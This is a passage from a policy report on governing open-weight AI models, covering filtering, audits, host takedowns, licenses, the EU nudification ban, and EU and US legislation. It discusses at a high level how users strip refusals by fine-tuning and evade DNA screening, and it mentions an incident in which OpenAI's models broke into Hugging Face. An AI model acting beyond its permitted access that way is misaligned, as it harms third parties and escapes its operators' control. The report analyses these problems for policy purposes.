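An image model may be able to produce images of child sexual abuse without having seen any, by combining what it has learned about children with what it has learned from adult sexual images. Besides removing illegal pictures from the training data, a developer therefore has to remove either images of children or adult sexual images. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested filtering out images of children. The best automatic method found 94 percent of them, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions.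 Using children wearing glasses as a legal stand-in for abuse images, the researchers concluded that current filters give limited protection to closed models and none to open ones, because users can retrain an open model. Filtering also made the models worse at depicting harmless subjects such as playgrounds.

Removing sexual content instead would affect ordinary users less, but such content is hard to define, and researchers later got explicit images from the filtered version of Stable Diffusion as well. Such filters are also hard to test. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated abuse images, points out that researchers cannot legally produce the material to test a model. It is not known whether removing 99.9 percent of the relevant images would be enough.

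### Audits, staged release and who can afford them

Any of these protections may fail, so a developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be without them. One way to find out is a full-access audit, in which outside experts can examine and retrain the model as well as ask it questions. AISI's safeguards researchers rate these audits, along with careful choice of training data, among the most important measures for open models.

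Few developers have published results from hostile retraining of their models before release. In March 2026, *Open Technical Problems* identified only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had done so. Thinking Machines Lab has since done similar work on Inkling. Careful testing can put a developer behind its rivals. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for additional safety tests, while DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable results. The paper proposes stricter conditions for more capable models, perhaps including the release of some weights only to verified users.

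Staged release, which Z.AI used for GLM-5.3, probably reveals accidental problems better than criminal plans, since a patient criminal can wait until the model can be downloaded. *Open Technical Problems* also discusses a halfway stage in which users run part of the model and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. This preserves some control, but the constant exchange of data slows the model down, and users might reconstruct the missing part.

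The imaginary large laboratory could afford all of this. Its main expense might be correcting a faulty filter, because the fault may be discovered only after a long training run and the model could then need to be trained again.

Running a filter is fairly cheap for a small developer. The run in *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and a smaller dataset would need less. The expert knowledge needed to build a filter costs more. The university group could reuse the published code, but a list of English keywords would catch little in its neglected language, so somebody would have to build and check a new one. For a model that writes only passable text, that effort would probably prevent very little harm. Shared filters like those the Singapore Consensus calls for would help groups like this one most.

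The start-up can't filter the model's original training data, because another company has already trained the model. It can check whether its fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, and free software such as TamperBench makes that easier. A thorough search for weaknesses takes more work. Hossain and colleagues made 40 attempts with each of nine attacks, or 360 for a single model. An audit of biological or hacking risks would also require specialists, whom a company of a dozen people is unlikely to employ. For dangers that were already in the model, the start-up could reasonably rely on the original developer's audit, if there was one and it covered retrained versions. The start-up would still have to test for any dangerous abilities that its own training might have added, but there should be few of these to check in a model that handles insurance claims.

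## Can use be controlled after release?

Governments and companies can still control the use of an open model wherever the user depends on somebody else, such as a download site, a cloud company, a card network or a DNA supplier. They can do little about a model that runs on a home computer, and such a model is all most people need to make fake sexual images or write scam messages. The largest models are easier to police because few people own a machine that can run them.

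### The case for regulating uses

Some of the best-known advocates of open models want laws to regulate how people use AI rather than how developers build models. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's top AI executive, favored "regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). In a public letter, *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), the computer scientist Andrew Ng explained that a model is a technology, while a chat site or a medical device that uses it is an application. Writing in TIME the next year, Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb, so Ng would regulate the finished product.

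Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, a post for a16z, cites the internet as a precedent. Lawmakers did not regulate the protocols that carry web pages and email, but people who used a website or an email to break the law were still held responsible. Perault accepts that prosecutors may need technical training to enforce the law against people who misuse AI. a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast from January 2026, argues that rules on development are also hard to define, easy to get around and likely to go out of date. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that regulating applications can make the people most responsible for a harm directly liable.

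The motor comparison works well for products, because a regulator can inspect a medical device before a hospital buys it and can find the manufacturer if the device fails. But someone who runs a model at home to commit a crime has no product for a regulator to inspect.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, also supports open weights but would give developers more duties. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 post on Buytaert's blog, dri.es, proposes placing each duty on whoever controls the relevant decision. Developers control training, testing and release. Hosts control what they check in uploaded files and what they show about a model's origin. Companies that build products decide which data and tools the model can reach, and when a person must approve its actions. Users answer for deliberate misuse. Responsibility for road safety is divided in a similar way.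 Carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need a license, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

Buytaert would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model made such harm that much easier, but expected that one eventually would.

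This plan covers more than a law on harmful uses alone, because it still requires developers to test their models. But it has the same gap after release, because when someone runs a model privately, only that person controls it, and they may be using it to commit a crime.

### Licenses that forbid harmful uses

Developers can forbid certain uses in the license or in a separate acceptable use policy, but most popular models come with no such policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2 percent had a page or license that mentioned an acceptable use policy. About 61 percent used a permissive open-source license, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lets people use the model for almost anything. Alibaba has a usage policy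 for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 percent of the sample, but the models' pages and licenses don't mention it.

Where a use policy does exist, the developer might struggle to enforce it. Chae and colleagues note that US courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless users had proper notice of them. A permissive license can also contradict the policy by granting broad rights without conditions. Open-source licenses rest on copyright, which may not cover a model's weights because the law requires a human author. Chae and colleagues propose writing standard use policies into licenses designed for open models. This would strengthen developers' legal position, but they still wouldn't know who was breaking the terms.

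No developer appears to have won a well-known court case against someone who misused an open model. Hosts have occasionally acted when a license was broken. Hugging Face removed several models that made China's president, Xi Jinping, appear to sing, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. In one case, a Hugging Face co-founder explained that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of separate underlying software. The company left up similar models of Joe Biden.

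Licenses probably influence companies more than they influence criminals. The imaginary start-up that handles insurance claims has customers and a reputation to lose, so it would likely check what the original developer allows. If the university group forbade fraud in its license, a scammer would have little reason to follow it.

### What happens when a host removes a model

A hosting site can see who uploaded a model, how the uploader describes it, any sample images and how often it is downloaded, but not what people who download it do with their copies. Terms of service alone have not kept abusive models off these sites. Hawkins and colleagues counted the downloadable variants depicting real people and noted that these broke the hosting sites' terms.

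The best-documented test of whether models can be removed after release began in May 2025, when Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. The Oxford Internet Institute welcomed the decision in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* and expected it to remove all of the roughly 35,000 model variants that Hawkins and colleagues had studied. Researchers at the University of Zurich later found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people.

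Civitai's users had already started saving copies of models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a chat group with hundreds of members who re-uploaded deleted models in batches. More than 5,000 were on Hugging Face by July 2025, about a tenth of the number Civitai had deleted. The models' names on Hugging Face didn't indicate whom they depicted, but the archivists also ran a public website that showed where to find each one.

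Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* tested how Hugging Face responded to complaints. It found dozens of models explicitly designed for making sexual images of female celebrities, including one for making a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, and sent the company their addresses. Hugging Face removed some but not all of the models and did not ban the users who had uploaded many of them. The company said its team was always working to identify content that broke its rules and asked people to report any they found.

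Hugging Face could have caught exact copies of banned models without waiting for complaints. Civitai identifies each file by a hash, a code calculated from the file's contents, and identical files have the same hash on any site. If hosts shared a list of hashes for banned models, they could block those files at upload. This wouldn't catch altered files, so hosts would still need people to review suspicious uploads.

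The removals probably reduced casual use. Before the ban, anyone could type a celebrity's name into Civitai and download a model. Afterward, they had to know that an archive existed. But the 5,000 copies are a minimum count of what survived, because they were all on one site and nobody can count the copies people kept on their own computers.

Hosts have much more control over images generated on their own servers. By 5 December 2023, Civitai had used a filter meant to keep out children's features on more than 1.4 million images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. That figure is little evidence of how well the filter worked, and people who had downloaded the models could generate images without it.

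### Home computers, rented servers and what a cloud company sees

A model's size largely determines whether outsiders can notice its use. A model normally runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes, but users can compress it to about half a byte with some loss of quality. The compressed weights then need roughly half a gigabyte of memory per billion parameters, and running the model takes some more.

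| Parameters | Memory for compressed weights | Typical machine | Who else might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.5 gigabytes | Ordinary laptop or gaming computer | Nobody |
| 70 billion | 35 gigabytes | Expensive home workstation | Usually nobody |
| 1 trillion | 500 gigabytes | Server with several data-center chips | The cloud company, if the user rents the server |

Suppose someone runs the trillion-parameter model on eight 80-gigabyte chips, rented from a cloud company at $3 an hour each. That costs $24 an hour, or about $580 a day. A criminal gang could afford that, but renting would leave behind an account and a payment record. Buying a server avoids those records but can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a government weapons program could easily afford and a lone attacker probably couldn't.

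This barrier is likely to weaken. Developers keep making small models more capable, so a home computer can do more each year with the same memory. A few high-end desktop computers already have enough memory to run models with several hundred billion parameters, though slowly.

How much a cloud company can see depends on the service it sells. If it offers a ready-to-use model, it has much the same controls as a closed developer. If it only rents out computers, it knows who is paying, which chips they use and how much data moves in and out, but usually not what the customer is running. Hospitals and banks want that privacy, so a rule requiring cloud companies to inspect everything customers run would take away one of the main reasons to use an open model.

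Identity checks are less intrusive and would at least give investigators a name. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty covered training, so it would not have flagged a criminal who rented a server to run a finished model. Identity checks also fail when criminals use someone else's account. The ARTEX users who stole login keys for AI services, for example, would have appeared in the records as the customers they stole from.

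Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, wants companies that host open models to build teams that look for patterns of abuse, as the leading laboratories with closed models do. Fishman co-founded Cinder, which sells safety services to AI companies, and acknowledges this commercial interest. Fishman argues that monitoring may slow dangerous users down but will not stop terrorists from running models on their own equipment.

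### Criminal law and the EU ban on "nudification" apps

Fraud, extortion and hacking are crimes whatever tool the offender uses. Lawmakers can also make it a crime to possess or supply a tool, which lets police act before anyone has used it.

The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offense to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. If police find such a tool on a seized laptop, they don't have to prove that it produced a particular picture. The developer of an ordinary image generator does not commit the offense just because somebody could misuse the generator.

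For violent crime, Fishman wants Congress to specify that deliberately fine-tuning a model to facilitate violence counts as premeditation, and that doing so for a designated terrorist organization counts as material support. He would not make the original model's developer more liable. Such laws would let prosecutors bring more charges, but police would still need a reason to search the offender's computer. In the Wisconsin images case, they had one only because the defendant allegedly sent pictures over Instagram.

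The European Union's ban on supplying such tools took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexual activity without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A supplier breaks the law by offering an AI system intended to make such material, and can also break it by offering a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces the material and lacks reasonable safeguards.

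The rule for general systems applies only if the system can produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification". People can easily train an add-on that makes an open image model depict a particular person, so the rule's effect on these models depends largely on whether courts consider that a significant modification. If they do, the base model's developer faces little legal risk from what people do with add-ons. Otherwise, the developer needs safeguards that still work after someone trains an add-on, and few do. The regulation makes some allowance for open developers, because the correction they are expected to make when people get around a safeguard depends on how they released the system.

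It is also unclear whether the ban covers model weights released on their own, because it applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of European politicians, calls for the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well as "gateway" sites that link to nudification tools.

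The ban also covers using an AI system to make this material, but the AI Act's duties on users don't apply to people acting for purely personal reasons. National criminal law therefore has to deal with someone at home who makes fake nudes of a colleague.

Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. Their main protection was asking users to confirm, usually by ticking a box, that the person in the photograph had consented. Mantzarlis tried ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The test could not show that a site had broken the law, because the law protects identifiable people and the person in the picture didn't exist. Mantzarlis suggests letting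 testers use real photographs that people have donated for the purpose, or giving regulators a full view of how the sites process pictures.

At least two sites sent photographs to a model labeled Qwen. Closing such a site cuts off its users, but the operator can open another with the same open model. Such sites are easy to use. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) describes a service that requires only an email address and provides the first few images for free.

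It is too early to judge the EU's ban on AI nudification tools from its first day. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools. One site governed by Estonian law appeared to have shut down. But some countries were not ready to enforce the ban. The Austrian Green party, Grüne (2026), complained that Austria had not named a responsible authority, and Ireland's AI office was only five months old.

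The sites drew 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide. If they blocked every visitor from the EU, they would lose only about a sixth of their traffic. Closing a site would stop all its traffic, so it matters whether regulators can reach the operators and the companies they depend on.

### Payments, banks and DNA suppliers

Payment companies can stop a business from selling abuse without knowing which model it uses. Their pressure on Civitai achieved what the site's own terms had not. Shultz and colleagues would make this less haphazard by giving payment providers, app stores, hosts and domain registrars a legal duty to check the businesses they serve. They also suggest a "failure to prevent" rule, based on British law, which would make a company liable for not doing enough to stop the abuse.

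The nudification sites may give away a few images, but they need paying customers to survive, so losing card payments would hurt them. They can switch to cryptocurrency, though this probably puts off some customers. The volunteers who archived Civitai's models had no sales to lose because they charged nothing.

Banks can also help prevent fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most victims tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer. That gives banks a financial reason to delay suspicious payments and question customers, whether a person or a model wrote the scam message. The rule also works against a scammer running a small private model that nobody can monitor.

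For biological weapons, the nearest equivalent is DNA screening, which also works no matter which model the attacker used. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer belongs to a real laboratory with a reason to place the order.

Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily, but coverage and quality vary. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The researchers did not produce a virus, but the test showed that screening was much weaker in practice than its supporters hoped. Screening also has to keep up with AI. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported that AI design tools could rewrite the genes for known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Software updates then caught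 most of the rewritten versions that were likely to work. Suppliers can install such updates without anyone recalling a model.

### Following one abusive model

The table follows a model from its creation to the images it produces, in a hypothetical case where someone wants fake nudes of a colleague and decides to share the model with strangers as well.

| Stage | Who could stop it | What gets past them |
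|---|---|---|
| The person trains an add-on at home with the colleague's photographs | Nobody sees it, though the base model's developer could have made it harder by leaving sexual images out of the training data | Older base models without that filtering |
| The person uploads the add-on | The host can review it, refuse it and ban the account | A new file that matches no list and has an innocent description |
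| Strangers find and download it | The host can delete it after a complaint, and search engines can stop listing it | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| A website uses it to sell images | Regulators, payment companies, and the businesses that host the site or carry its advertising | Operators who reopen under another name or move abroad |
| Someone runs it on a home computer | Nobody | Everything |
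| Someone posts the images | The platform can remove them and report the user, and police can then search the computer | Images that stay private |

The colleague's best protection comes in the middle of this sequence, when strangers need a host or a website to get the add-on. Acting then can greatly reduce how many people use it, but it doesn't stop the person who trained it. That person could skip the upload, make the images and keep them without the colleague ever knowing.

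New rules in the United States and Britain strengthen the last stage by requiring platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, according to Shultz and colleagues. Removal can spare a victim much of the humiliation, but someone usually has to find the images first, and the model can produce more.

### Would a ban deter anyone?

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that governments should ban open models that fail a safety assessment and that such a ban would work better than people expect. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, says a bad actor would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. A banned model would survive only underground, and ordinary companies and users would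 find it about as unattractive as stolen card details and other dark-web goods. MacCarthy also points out that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people still get them.

The article quotes the opposite view from Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI. Peng says people share published weights around the world "in minutes", so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the model.

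MacCarthy overstates how much offenders depend on large companies. Civitai's users built their own index of banned models, and people can share weights over BitTorrent, as Mistral did with Mixtral. But Peng's argument doesn't show that a ban would be useless, because many people who misuse AI are not especially determined. The popularity of sites that need only a photograph and an email address suggests that convenience matters a lot.

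How much a ban would help depends on the harm. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model and a ban deters 900 of them. The ban would spare most of the victims if these people wanted to make fake nudes. But if they wanted to start a pandemic, the remaining 100 would probably include the most committed, and a single success could be catastrophic.

The models most likely to fail a test for catastrophic risk are near-frontier ones, which few people can run without renting a server. A ban on hosting these models or renting them out could therefore stop many dangerous users as well as casual ones, at least until smaller models caught up. It would be much less effective against a small image generator that people already have on their own computers.

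A ban would also take the model away from people with good reasons to use it, such as the security team at Hugging Face, which relied on an open model to investigate the break-in. Once copies are circulating, a ban mostly hurts these law-abiding users, while the most dangerous users may lose very little. A ban imposed before the weights are released is much more likely to meet Buytaert's second condition, that blocking a model must meaningfully reduce the danger, because there are no public copies to save.

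## What do laws and bills require of open developers?

No AI law in the European Union or the United States outright bans publishing a powerful model's weights. EU law exempts open developers from some paperwork, but only while their models stay below its threshold for systemic risk. State laws such as California's apply equally to open and closed models and put most duties on large companies. The US government's review of new models did not cover open ones, while bills in Congress would let officials block a release.

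### The European Union's two lines

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, including by offering it for download. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations, about the amount used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. The guidelines allow for exceptions, such as narrow models above this threshold and unusually versatile models below it.

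A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give other companies the information they need to build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from the two documentation duties and the representative requirement, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. This division is sensible because anyone can inspect published weights but can't tell from them which books or websites the developer used.

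To qualify for the relief, a developer must let people use, change and share the model freely and must not charge for it. The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must all be public. Many models that people call open may not meet these conditions. Meta's Llama license, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

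The relief ends once a model has "systemic risk", which the Act ties to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first line, has such abilities. The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the line, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is weaker than its training compute suggests, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

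Providers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce the risks they pose across the EU. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. Testing suits open models because developers can do it before release. The other duties fit less well, because developers who can't see how people use downloaded copies will learn of many incidents only from the news, and guarding weights against theft achieves little once they are published.

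The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026. For that first year, it promised to treat companies that had signed its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, as acting in good faith even if they hadn't yet carried out all of it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

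The Act also lets the Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open model, such an order would affect little beyond the official download.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Fine-tuning an open model does not usually make someone its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. They then have to document only the changes and the new training data.

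The imaginary start-up with the insurance model is far below this threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the original model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24. Fine-tuning the whole model on 100 million tokens of insurance documents would take about 4.2 × 10^19 operations. The start-up would have to do 50,000 times as much training before the EU treated it as a provider.

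Developers of open models don't always publish their training compute, so a modifier may not know what a third of it is. In that case, the guidelines allow the modifier to use a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't.

The test measures only how much training someone did. Stripping a model's refusals with a few dozen examples takes a negligible amount of computing power, so someone who does this does not become a provider, even if the result is far more useful to criminals. National criminal law and the EU's ban on nudification tools may still apply to that person, but the rules for general-purpose models do not.

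The guidelines are not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation of the Act.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's legislature passed a related law, SB 315, in 2026. All three start at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state laws with a federal draft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that US states and other countries broadly agree that frontier developers should have duties, but disagree on definitions and scope. For example, the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations has to test it for systemic risks to offer it in the EU, but has no duties under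 SB 53 for that model.

California and New York add a second threshold, based on company revenue. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and decides whether to release a model. New York's legislature first passed a version based on spending $100 million on computing power, but the governor and legislators agreed to bring the law closer to California's.

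Smaller frontier developers in California must still publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, covering matters such as its intended uses. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York will allow 72 hours for incident reports. California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but SB 53 does not let the state stop a release.

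Neither law exempts open models or gives them extra duties. SB 53 counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it, so publishing the weights requires the same report as selling access. The safety framework has to explain how the company protects its unreleased weights, so deliberately publishing weights does not break the security rules.

The revenue threshold may nonetheless favor open developers, because a company that gives its main product away can spend heavily on training and still earn little. In California, an open laboratory with billions from investors and $400 million in sales would not have to publish a safety framework, while a closed competitor with a similar model and $600 million in sales would. A subsidiary of a large company such as Meta does not get this advantage, because the law counts the whole group's revenue.

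### A federal review without open models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 around the start of June 2026. It set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The administration's framework for those reviews followed in August and left out open models, which MacCarthy wanted included.

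Excluding open models is odd on safety grounds, because an open release, unlike a closed one, can't be undone. The government was also able to test such models, since CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had already tested Kimi K3 in July. Politics may explain the exclusion better, because the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had encouraged American companies to publish open models, and even a voluntary review can delay a release.

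It is unclear whether the exclusion still holds, but federal oversight has tightened since August. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". It also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If that deadline applies to every frontier developer, it covers those that publish their weights, whether or not the government reviews their models. But the rules remain executive policy, which a president can change much faster than Congress can change a law.

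### The FRONTIER Act

Three bills in Congress would put federal oversight into law. None has passed, and any that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The FRONTIER Act, which has the longest history, grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. LawAI, a legal research institute, said the draft's rules on transparency and incident reporting were similar to those in California and New York.

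Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Trahan as a co-sponsor, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since produced a revised version. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

The July version applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts their developers into three tiers. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

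| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside auditor check compliance every year; register with the government; report catastrophic risks |
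| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Give a licensed verification organization continuing access to judge whether the safety measures are adequate |

The $50 million revenue threshold would cover many well-funded open laboratories that fall below California's $500 million threshold. Fines would also be higher, up to $1 million per violation per day, so publishing a required framework a month late could cost about $30 million.

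The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no exemption for open models, and one clause applies to them specifically. The clause gives releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold access to a closed model and then decided to publish its weights would therefore need a new report.

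Giving outsiders a model mainly so they can evaluate it does not count as deployment. The imaginary laboratory could therefore wait to publish the report until it releases the weights, even if it lets security specialists test the model first.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also affects which baseline a developer should use. It excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained, adaptable AI model. An open developer therefore couldn't excuse dangerous answers by showing that rival models already give them. This is close to the pre-AI baseline, at least for information. Another clause covers weapons help that is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that help from an existing open model is public. Regulators or courts would have to decide how to reconcile the two clauses.

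Under a different clause, the verification organizations would judge whether a very large developer's safety measures are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could cite the privacy and research benefits of open weights.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

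Officials could stop an open model only before its weights were released, but the July bill sets no waiting period, so a developer could publish its report on the day of release. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally, so officials might learn of a serious danger earlier. But only very large developers would have a verification organization that has continuing access and must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours.

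The new Under Secretary for AI Security could raise the bill's compute and dollar thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

Federal proposals to limit state AI laws have changed since the summer. The Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, and Trahan's office named the laws in California, New York and Illinois as its targets. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI, so they would have kept authority over much of the harmful use. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, called it "a bold bet" to displace those state laws when the federal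 version might not survive review. It also criticized the July bill for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws.

### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring developers of advanced models to get government approval before releasing them. For open weights, a check before release has a clear advantage over an emergency order, since officials wouldn't have to notice the danger and intervene in time. But a slow agency could hold up a harmless model. Like the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act would leave testing to independent verification organizations.

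The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators do the testing themselves. They would work inside the companies and examine models before any use, even internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline in November and a discussion draft, reported by Targeted News Service, on 2 December. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

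The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal for compulsory CAISI tests that would let developers go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The institute warned that the rule would have little force unless CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up. It also thought government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. CAISI would have more developers to test if the rule also covered near-frontier open developers. A missed deadline would also matter more for an open model, because a late test result could not undo its release.

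The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This seems to fit an accident like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It fits less well when a criminal uses a downloaded model to attack a bank, since the model is then doing what its user wants. If someone fine-tunes an open model and the altered version causes harm by accident, a court might have to decide which developer is responsible.

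The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If that gap holds, open models could match today's best closed models at hacking long before the regular tests started.

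All three bills concentrate on advanced models, so they would require little of a developer of small models. It is harder to decide what to require of a small team that trains or modifies a powerful model. Under the MONITOR Act, for instance, the team might need approval for every altered version, or the original developer's approval might cover them all. Requiring approval for every fine-tuned copy would overwhelm a regulator, since people upload thousands of them, but exempting them all would let someone publish a version with its safeguards removed.

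### The three developers under each set of rules

Only a few of these rules change a developer's duties because a model is open. The EU reduces duties for models released under open licenses, the August framework removed open models from federal review, and the July FRONTIER Act requires a new report when a company opens a model it had kept closed. The model's power matters in all of these rules. Larger companies have extra duties in California, in New York and under the July FRONTIER Act, while the EU's two thresholds for general-purpose models depend only on the model.

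To apply the rules, suppose the university group trains a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. This takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/800 of the EU's lower threshold. The start-up fine-tunes its insurance model as described above. The large laboratory trains its model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It earned $1 billion last year. Over the past three years, it earned $2 billion and spent $4 billion on AI.

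| Rules | University group | Start-up | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | No duties as a provider | No duties as a provider, because it changed the model too little | All duties, including those for systemic risk; the open license gives no relief |
| California's SB 53 (in force) and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None | None | Safety framework, model report and incident reports |
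| Federal review (executive policy) | None | None | None for an open model, if the August exclusion still holds |
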